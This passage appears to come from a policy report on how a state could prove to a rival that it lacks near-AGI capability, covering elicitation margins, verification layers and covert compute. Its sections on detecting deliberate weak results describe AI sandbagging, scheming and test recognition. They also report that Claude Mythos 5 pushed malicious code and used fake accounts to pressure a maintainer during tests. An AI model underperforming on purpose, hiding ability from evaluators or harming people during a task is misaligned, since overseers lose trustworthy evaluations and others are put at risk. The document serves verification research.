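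The rule costs more to follow on longer tasks. AISI finds that a task requires millions of tokens if it takes a person an hour, and billions if it takes a week. If the trend continued, a six-month project would need 10 to 26 times as many tokens as a week-long one, or tens of billions for a single attempt. At the per-token cost of AISI's most expensive runs, 20 billion tokens would cost at most $24,000, which a government could easily afford. It would be harder to find enough six-month projects with human results to compare against.

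### Setting a safety margin

Testers who cannot find a model's ceiling can still ask whether it would stay below the threshold even if their tests had missed much of its ability. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then extrapolated from the growth of earlier years to a near-worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against human opposition.

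METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared every technique it knew would greatly improve the model's performance. A rival state would not accept such an assurance, so its testers would have to be better at elicitation than the developer. They could check this by having both teams work separately on the same model. If the developer's team scored higher on any task, the testers' methods would not be strong enough. The testers would also need a way to keep their best methods secret, since running them on the prover's computers could reveal them.

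The verifier would then add the gain it expects over the period of the claim and require the total to stay below the threshold. Gains in time horizon are easiest to count in doublings, because doublings can be added. To use invented numbers, suppose the two states have set the threshold at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, and the claim is meant to hold for six months.

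| Step | Doublings added | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Result with the testers' best elicitation | – | 20 hours |
| Upper end of the measurement error | 1 | 40 hours |
| Scaffolds and further training that the testers missed | 2 | 160 hours |
| Six months of progress, doubling every four months | 1.5 | about 450 hours |

The total is below 1,000 hours, so the claim passes with 1.1 doublings to spare. At the same pace of progress, it would expire after about ten and a half months, and the verifier would have to test again. If progress were 60 percent faster, the total after six months would be about 840 hours, and the claim would barely pass. If the time horizon doubled every two months, the total would be 1,280 hours and the claim would fail, even with the same test result.

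The allowance for missed elicitation is the hardest to justify because the evidence doesn't support a single figure. METR gained nothing by switching scaffolds, while AISI's estimate rose sevenfold, or nearly three doublings, when it raised the token limit. Testers who had already used high token limits and several good scaffolds could defend a smaller allowance. An honest prover therefore benefits from thorough testing, even though it raises the measured score.

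### Sudden gains and many copies

The margin depends on progress continuing at roughly the expected pace. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, but then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly exceeded that trend. It could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. In the example above, an unexpected jump of a little over one doubling would use up the whole margin.

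Developers often hope that a weaker ability will appear before the dangerous one and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two may arrive too close together for the next round of tests to catch the first, or may appear at the same time because one improvement produces both. A better elicitation method could suddenly bring out both abilities in models that inspectors had already approved. More frequent tests would help with gradual progress but not with a jump between tests.

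The margin may also fail if an ability appears only when many copies of a model work together. Most tests measure one copy, or a few copies with different roles. Results for small teams are mixed. In Starace's experiment, a scaffold with a planner, a worker and a reviewer did better than a single agent on the harder questions when it used Anthropic's models, but not when it used Google's or OpenAI's.

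A test of one copy of a model might not predict what a larger effort can achieve. Riegler and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly redesigned a team of AI agents and had it search a widely used web browser for flaws. In seven days on 192 chips, the project found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, using a model that anyone could download.

A state with 100,000 chips could organize a far larger team, and testing it at full size would require the verifier to take over the prover's datacenters for weeks. The verifier could instead test teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies on the same long project and see whether the results level off. As with token limits, the results might level off only because the testers organized the larger teams badly.

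## How would a rival know it had tested the best system at full strength?

Unlike the testers in the last section, a suspicious verifier cannot assume that the developer is honest. A weak result could mean that the developer submitted an inferior model or altered its best one to perform badly. The model might also hold back without anyone telling it to, which could fool the developer as well.

### Submitting a weaker model

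A developer's best model is often one that outsiders cannot use. On October 5, 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The next day, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions.

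A rival that tested every model Anthropic was selling that week would have missed the one that found the shortest-routes proof. The proof doesn't show how far ahead of the models on sale the internal model was, since Anthropic may have used far more computing time on the problem than a customer would. But outsiders knew about the model only because its result was published, and a state hiding its best model would not publish that model's results.

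OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November 2026. Data the company published on November 22 already included an unreleased successor that did better than GPT-6.2 on OpenAI's measure of text prediction (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Even a short lead could matter. In the last section's worked example, an unreleased model about four and a half months ahead of the tested one would use up the whole safety margin.

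### Tying the tested model to the best one

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A rival given similar access would also want evidence that no stronger model existed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its developer describes, that its test results are genuine, that declared work accounts for all the computing at known datacenters, and that the state has no hidden datacenters. Good testing covers only the second check, and a gap in any of the other three could let a stronger model go unnoticed.

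Records of training runs would give the verifier a list of the models that exist. If developers also sent the verifier a hash of each model copy as they saved it, the verifier could later confirm that it had received the copy it asked for.

The verifier would still have to decide which model to test. Random sampling works well for catching an operator who falsifies many records, but poorly for finding a single outstanding model. If a company had 50 finished models and the verifier tested ten at random, it would have a 20 percent chance of including the best one. Choosing the model with the most training compute might not work either, because a model trained with a better method can outperform one trained with more compute.

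Internal use is probably a better guide. A developer's researchers have a strong incentive to do their hardest work with the best model available, so the verifier should be able to identify that model from logs of their work. The verifier could then compare its hash with that of the tested model. The developer might take its best model out of service before making the claim, but logs going back several months would show the switch. A model that nobody had used yet would appear only in the training records.

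Two measures in Scher's catalog could help. The first is a periodic statement signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Scher proposes it for confirming that a company is not doing forbidden research, but employees could also confirm that the company has no model stronger than the one it submitted. Each signature adds a person who would have to lie to hide a stronger one, although a government could pressure all of them. The second is to test models for unexplained gains in ability. If a declared model improves more than its recorded training would suggest, it may have learned from a stronger model that the developer kept back.

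A model trained on hidden computers would appear in none of a declared company's records.

### Detecting a deliberately weak result

Even when the verifier has the right model, whether the developer can help it check a weak result depends on who might be responsible for that result. If the model may be holding back by itself, an honest developer will also want to know, and can share the model's training data and records of its earlier work. If the developer weakened the model, it will share only what supports the deception. Both are realistic worries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed when told to, and other research in which some did so as part of scheming that nobody had asked for.

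*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether experts could tell when a model was performing below its ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal calculations and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed.

A check that weak gives a verifier almost no information. If it flagged half of the altered models and half of the unaltered ones, a verifier who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a model had been altered would still think so after a clean result.

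Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance, whereas changing the prompts did not work reliably. But the training sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

That ambiguity is a serious problem for proving deceit, but less so for finding out what the prover could do. If a model stays below the threshold after the best further training, it hardly matters whether its earlier scores were deliberately low. If its score rises, the verifier can use the higher score, whatever the reason. The two states should agree on this rule beforehand, since otherwise an honest prover could be accused of cheating because its model learned something during the test.

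Further training also has limits as a check. It requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a project that takes six months. Testers could train the model on shorter tasks and hope that the recovery carries over to longer ones, but the result with five prepared models doesn't show that it would. The verifier would also need to control the training, because a prover that ran it could falsely report a poor result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* calls for more research into whether the method will keep working.

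Neuropsychologists use another approach to identify patients who exaggerate memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing will score about as well as chance. Someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers to avoid them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser would get about 25 right, and 15 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time.

*Below-Chance Blindness* looked for below-chance scores in small language models instructed to underperform and did not find them, though the pattern of the models' answers did show signs of underperformance. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), studied that pattern but warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the scores and the answer patterns of a weak one. A state would be unlikely to let its model score below chance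 anyway, because it wants the model to look somewhat less able than AGI, and such a model would score well above chance on most tests.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested, and newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though nobody was harmed. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that when researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos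 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The incident shows how hard it can be to interpret a test once the model may have recognized that it is being tested. If two teams with good access cannot agree on why a model behaved better, a rival will have trouble establishing why one scored worse. The incident is not evidence of underperformance, however, because Mythos 5 attacked its targets vigorously even though it often reasoned that they were simulated.

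The model's own explanations may not settle the matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

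A verifier could instead compare the model's test results with its everyday work. Suppose internal logs show that a model completed 60 of 100 research tasks for the company's staff, but it completes only 30 of 100 equally hard tasks in the verifier's test. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Establishing that the tasks are equally hard is difficult, though, because staff may give a model the work they expect it to do well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' ability to recognize tests among its reasons for putting evaluators inside companies, where they can see more than the final version of a model.

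### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Measuring perplexity does not require setting the model any tasks. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

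A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*-th, and the text has *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*].

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, or loss, measured on its own internal source code. It puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2.7.

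Perplexity would be convenient for a verifier. Nobody has to write six-month tasks to measure it, and it has remained useful while many tests became too easy, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

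Kaplan made this objection in December, using OpenAI's own models. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) gives most of the figures, which come from a combined score of general ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
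| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rival watching only loss would have seen hardly any progress while OpenAI learned to build models that reason.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download that have the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such downloadable models, with a 95 percent confidence range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a state could prove that its models' perplexity had not improved for a year and still have made about half a year of ordinary progress in ability.

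### Why weak results are easier to fake

Kaplan's other main objection is that a developer could easily game perplexity by making the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, auditors might be unable to tell gaming from a legitimate change in how the company trains its models.

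They still support a limit for companies, because they expect people to notice flagrant gaming and amend the rules. A verifier deciding whether to attack may not have time for that. It also faces a prover with far more at stake than a company that wants to release its next product early.

Most cheating on AI tests aims to raise a score, which is harder than lowering it. To raise a score, a developer needs a better model or advance knowledge of the questions, and testers can guard against the latter by writing new questions. Lowering a score takes no ability, and new questions don't prevent it, because a weakened model will fail those too. Customers also tend to find out when a company has exaggerated what its product can do, but an unreleased model has no customers to notice that a state has understated it.

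Perplexity might therefore be more useful for checking the prover's records than for measuring how close the prover is to AGI. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a model's perplexity were much higher than its recorded compute and data would predict, the verifier would have a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering, because an honest training run can also go wrong. The two sides would need a shared set of texts to measure perplexity on, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

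### What outside evaluators can see today

Companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

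METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed data on training compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

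Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and to share its main conclusions about risk. A rival government, unlike a reader who trusts METR, probably would not accept those conclusions without seeing the evidence.

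Inside access can also reveal disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two hostile governments would find such a dispute harder to resolve than these two organizations, which cooperate closely.

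An earlier review bears more directly on proving a negative. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's report did not establish this. Among other problems, the report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. A lack of public reports would not be evidence about an unreleased model.

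OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

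According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will have limited access, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

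### What a rival state would need

These arrangements could not reassure a rival state as they stand, because the company being examined controls too much of the process. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This criticism may be too harsh for a voluntary scheme whose evaluators can report publicly that a company has restricted them. But it is hard to rebut from a rival's point of view, because the prover could end the inspection when it became inconvenient.

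A verifier would need evaluators it had helped to choose, whose rights the company and its government could not withdraw without breaking an agreement. The evaluators would need the power to decide which models to test, using the training records and the logs of internal use, and the right to train a copy further. Their reports could leave out trade secrets but would have to say whether an unreleased model had reached the threshold, information that Transluce's terms would keep from the public.

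Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. That format would suit two suspicious states. The developer might claim that no model it holds reaches the agreed threshold, even after the evaluators have done their best to improve it with further training. The evaluators could then report whether they found a counterexample, how hard they looked and what the developer refused to show them.

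Evaluators would also need to work in more places. Current evaluators work at companies that invited them, but a state's strongest model might belong to a company that has not invited them or to a military laboratory.

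## Which combination of evidence could make the claim credible?

"We are far from AGI" is hard to check because nobody can say what finding would disprove it. The state would do better to make several narrow, numerical claims, each of which a single counterexample would disprove.

### A claim with limits

A state might claim, to use invented numbers, that it has no undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, has done no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and has no model with a time horizon above 20 hours, even when the rival's own testers try to elicit its best performance. The claim would expire after six months.

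| Clause | Doubt it answers | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents | A hidden datacenter big enough to train a frontier model | Smaller sites working together, or methods that need fewer chips |
| No training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Secret training on declared computers | Models trained with less compute, or before monitoring began |
| No model above a 20-hour time horizon under the rival's elicitation | Untested ability and deliberately weak results | A stronger model that the testers never saw, or what many copies could do together |
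| Valid for six months | Evidence that has gone out of date | A sudden jump in ability within the six months |

No clause deals directly with a secret research advance, so the two states have to allow for one by making the other limits stricter. Suppose, as before, that reaching the threshold takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods and that the compute required falls sixfold a year. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would become sufficient after 3.2 years. A tenfold secret advance would take 1.3 years off that, and an estimate of 10²⁸ that was ten times too high would take off another 1.3. Together they would leave seven months, just longer than the claim is meant to last. If the limit were 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same advance and error would leave no time.

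Limits like these define what inspectors should look for, but they can still be the wrong ones. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state proves that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given level, someone still has to show that meeting the limit addresses the rival's concern. The two states would probably argue about this more than about the measurements.

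The two states could also agree beforehand on what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a violation in itself. The prover would then know which requests it had to grant, and could refuse others without appearing to admit having the capability.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues also describe six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. These are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover a small research team.

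| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work adds up to the computing a site has done | Someone has to build the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
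| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues do not say how long that would take. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that verifying AI work in datacenters could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimated one to two years.

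Work on verification technology has barely started. In 2026 IFP was still recommending that the United States set up a consortium to build prototypes, shared testbeds and one fully verifiable datacenter. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor a country's computing power without its help. A state defending its claim next year would have to rely mostly on people, intelligence and chip records.

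The claim would need satellite images most for the part about hidden computers, because a tap or a power meter covers only the chips it is attached to. Baker and colleagues treat these images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because the images are less robust.

### When checks multiply

Checks reinforce one another if they fail for different reasons, as chip counts and satellite searches do. Suppose three checks each have a 70 percent chance of finding a covert project. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. By the updating formula from earlier, a rival who saw a 20 percent chance of a covert project would lower that estimate to 0.7 percent if all three checks found nothing.

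If there is a 10 percent chance that something defeats all three at once, and they otherwise work as before, the chance that they all miss the project rises to 12.4 percent. A clean result then lowers the rival's suspicion only to about 3 percent.

| Number of checks | Suspicion left if all are independent | Suspicion left with a 10% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 8.5% |
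| 2 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 2.5% |

In the right-hand column, adding checks could never bring suspicion below 2.4 percent. With three checks, halving the chance of a shared failure would lower suspicion to 1.9 percent, which is better than doubling the number of checks.

Several checks can fail together for ordinary reasons. A government that picks a small, loyal staff and keeps them on a closed site weakens whistleblowing, interviews and espionage at once. A spy among the inspectors could warn the prover about every visit. Two technical layers might use parts from the same supplier. A verifier that wants independent evidence should choose a set of checks that the prover could not defeat with a single precaution, such as factory records held abroad, old satellite images and interviews with former employees.

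Multiplying also works only for checks that test for the same violation. Different violations add up. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 situations that look alike to the verifier involve a false claim, and that the false claims divide as follows.

| Why the claim is false | Cases | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden datacenter | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Secret training on declared computers | 40 | 38 | 2 |
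| Stronger model held back, or a weakened one tested | 80 | 64 | 16 |

Of the 828 claims that pass the checks, 28 are false, so the remaining suspicion is 3.4 percent. Perfect monitoring of the declared computers would reduce that only to 3.1 percent. But if testers caught only half of the withheld or weakened models, suspicion would be 6.1 percent, too high for a rival that tolerates at most 5 percent. The prover gains most by improving its weakest evidence, which now probably concerns its unreleased models and any hidden computers.

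### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed public attempt to estimate what a hidden project could do accompanies the scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026). *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a deal that the United States and China make in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes how the two countries find each other's chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than about 2,800. They cannot trace roughly 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or the chips are out of service. Satellite images lead them to half of these untraced chips. For the rest, both governments offer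 cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, uses slightly different figures in the Astral Codex Ten essay, with 98.5 percent of chips located and 1.5 percent possibly hidden. The paper's model gives an 80 percent chance that China, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence.

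These shares are small, but by 2029 the stock is so large that a state hiding 1 percent of it would be far outside the limit in the sample claim. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the stock, 1 percent is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which in 100 days could perform nearly the 10²⁸ FLOP assumed above as the threshold.

Plan A's authors still expect a hidden project to progress slowly. According to a comment posted on their behalf under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. Alexander reports that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

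How long a shortage of computing power would hold back a covert project depends heavily on the deal itself. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, better methods would make up for a thirtyfold shortage in 1.9 years. For that to take ten years, efficiency could grow no more than 1.4-fold a year. In the scenario, regulators steer companies toward bigger training runs instead of better algorithms, and monitoring makes it hard for a covert team to use the best legal models for its research. Without such a deal, a state that denies having AGI cannot point to either restriction.

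### Years of clean evidence

The deal also changes what the verifier can infer from the passage of time. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 20 percent chance that a project was already hidden when the deal began, and would have a 30 percent chance each year of finding such a project. If it found nothing, its suspicion would fall to 15 percent after one year, 4 percent after five and 0.7 percent after ten.

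Years without evidence of a hidden project can build confidence only if the deal's control of new chips prevents anyone from starting another project in the meantime. Without that control, each such year would remove some doubt about old projects, but new ones could begin.

A project hidden well enough to escape one year's searches may escape them every year. If there is a 10 percent chance that the project is too well hidden for any of the searches to find, ten years of searches that find nothing lower suspicion to 3 percent instead of 0.7 percent. In the scenario, governments become very confident by 2040 largely because of new technology, including lie detectors that work and AI auditing that protects secrets, so the forecast is of little use to a state that has to reassure a rival now.

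The team does not treat its numbers as settled. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of further research the team wants, says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Criticism of the model

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that a limit on chips would hold. One argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Others answered that the scenario's plan restrains such research and that most progress in algorithms depends on scale. Defenders of the plan also pointed out that people have long tried to design brain-like AI without success. That is some evidence that such a discovery is hard, though it comes from a period when AI systems did little of the research.

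The plan would also make almost all AI research public. Publication makes it harder to hide an advance, but it gives covert teams every published advance. *AI 2040* itself describes a new way for models to learn on the job as potentially useful to hidden projects.

Politics may be the weaker part. In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy while assuming the political change it requires. Friedman notes that the scenario's authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. By their estimates, such a breakdown is about five times as likely as a successful covert project.

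*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a problem that would also affect a state's claim to lack a near-AGI capability. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a conclusion by quarreling experts that one probably exists. The essay also criticizes the scenario's plan for giving the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before they start destroying each other's computers. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and invited better designs.

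Leaders may also dismiss good evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan's rigor about what inspectors can count, but warns that officials can explain away signs of danger that the system finds. American analysts made the opposite error about Iraq when they explained away the absence of weapons.

### A shadow project

The limits on chips and time both depend on how much a hidden team could achieve with a given number of chips, and nobody has measured this. MIRI discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they thought a covert team might have, to see how far it got.

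The shadow team's results could replace some of the guesses in the crossing-time formula. If the team matched a known model with a tenth of the expected compute, inspectors would know to lower the limit on hidden chips tenfold. Slow progress would be weaker evidence, because a covert team might have better researchers or better luck. Like a test of a model, the experiment would give a lower bound on what a covert team could achieve.

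A shadow team is dangerous because it might succeed. MIRI's researcher is undecided, sometimes comparing the idea to hiring hackers to test a security system and sometimes to having "the good guys" follow "a ghost off of a cliff". If authorities could supervise such work safely, there would be much less reason to halt it. Any efficient method the team discovers could also leak, and a thief with more chips could take it much further.

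If two rivals had no treaty, the prover might mistake a shadow project run by the verifier alone for a covert attempt at AGI. If they ran it together, both would acquire whatever it discovered. They could limit the danger by having the team reproduce existing models with fewer chips and stop well below the threshold. This would measure efficiency gains without building anything more capable, but it could miss a method that works only for systems beyond today's.

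### A rival that keeps asking for more

A prover may fear that whatever it shows, its rival will ask for more. MIRI imagines "verification at gunpoint", in which leaders threaten to destroy a country's AI infrastructure unless it proves its innocence "to a level I find sufficient". That standard doesn't set how much evidence is enough.

Some new demands would be reasonable, since the limit on hidden chips has to fall as AI methods become more efficient. The two states could write a schedule for lowering the limit into the claim and revise it only in response to new efficiency measurements. They could then distinguish a demand that followed the schedule from one that a hostile government had invented.

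The two states could also agree in advance on the steps that follow an ambiguous finding. For example, the verifier might have ten days to ask for an explanation, the prover might have ten days to open the site, and both might promise not to act before the visit. These rules would address part of the complaint about *AI 2040*, though they couldn't force a frightened government to wait.

Reciprocity may restrain demands. If both states make the same claim and accept the same checks, each must accept whatever it asks of the other, as the United States realized with its "anytime anywhere" missile inspections. Reciprocity helps less if one side is far ahead, because that side has more secrets to lose and its rival may gladly accept the same checks in return.

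None of this evidence would stop a rival that wanted to attack for some other reason. The prover can avoid revealing secrets needlessly by starting with the least revealing evidence, such as chip purchases, and opening sensitive sites only if the rival responds. If the rival's demands never change with the evidence, the prover learns something about the rival's motives before revealing its own most valuable secrets.

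### When companies predict AGI soon

A government may deny being close to AGI while its leading companies say the opposite. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. On November 25, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

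If Washington replied that a company's opinion is not the state's, a rival might not accept the distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

The denial is better if it covers a stated period. Hassabis's forecast is compatible with a claim that the United States will not reach the threshold in the next six months. Legg's is harder to reconcile with that claim, because a 65 percent chance spread evenly over the 13 months to the end of 2027 comes to 30 percent in six months. Legg's forecast covers AGI built by anyone, and "Minimal AGI" may fall short of the two governments' defined threshold, but a rival that took the forecast literally could hardly accept a six-month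 denial.

AI company executives have reasons to sound optimistic, since they need investors and staff. Their forecasts are still some evidence, because they know about models outsiders have never seen. A government should therefore ask its companies privately for their forecasts, under the agreed definition, before it makes its claim. If a company expects to cross the threshold within the claim's term, the government should shorten the term or not make the claim. The government could also show the rival that the company's internal budgets and schedules match its forecast, though these documents would reveal a good deal about the company's plans.

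### Inspections that outlast the claim

The evidence may be out of date before inspectors finish collecting it. The IAEA took about two years to reach its conclusion on South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. METR needed 11 weeks to study the pace of research at one cooperative company.

In the earlier safety-margin example, a test result stayed valid for about ten and a half months if time horizons doubled every four months. After an 11-week inspection, about eight of those months would remain. If time horizons doubled every two months, the result would stay valid for just over five months, with less than three left after the inspection.

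Before either state makes a claim, the two can do much of the slow work, such as tracing chips and collecting hashes of training records. Resident inspectors could then update the evidence every week. The remaining task, testing new models, would have to begin while developers were still training them.

In a crisis, the prover could also pause its AI development. MIRI notes that inspectors can easily confirm that chips are off, although their owner then can't use them. The deal in *AI 2040* starts with a milder measure, halting all new training while companies continue to run existing models. Each side then installs devices in the other's datacenters to check for training.

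An offer to pause does not by itself show that a state is far from AGI. A state close to AGI may have more to lose from stopping, but if it has a good covert project, it could pause its declared computers and lose little. A pause gives inspectors time, but they still have to look for hidden sites.

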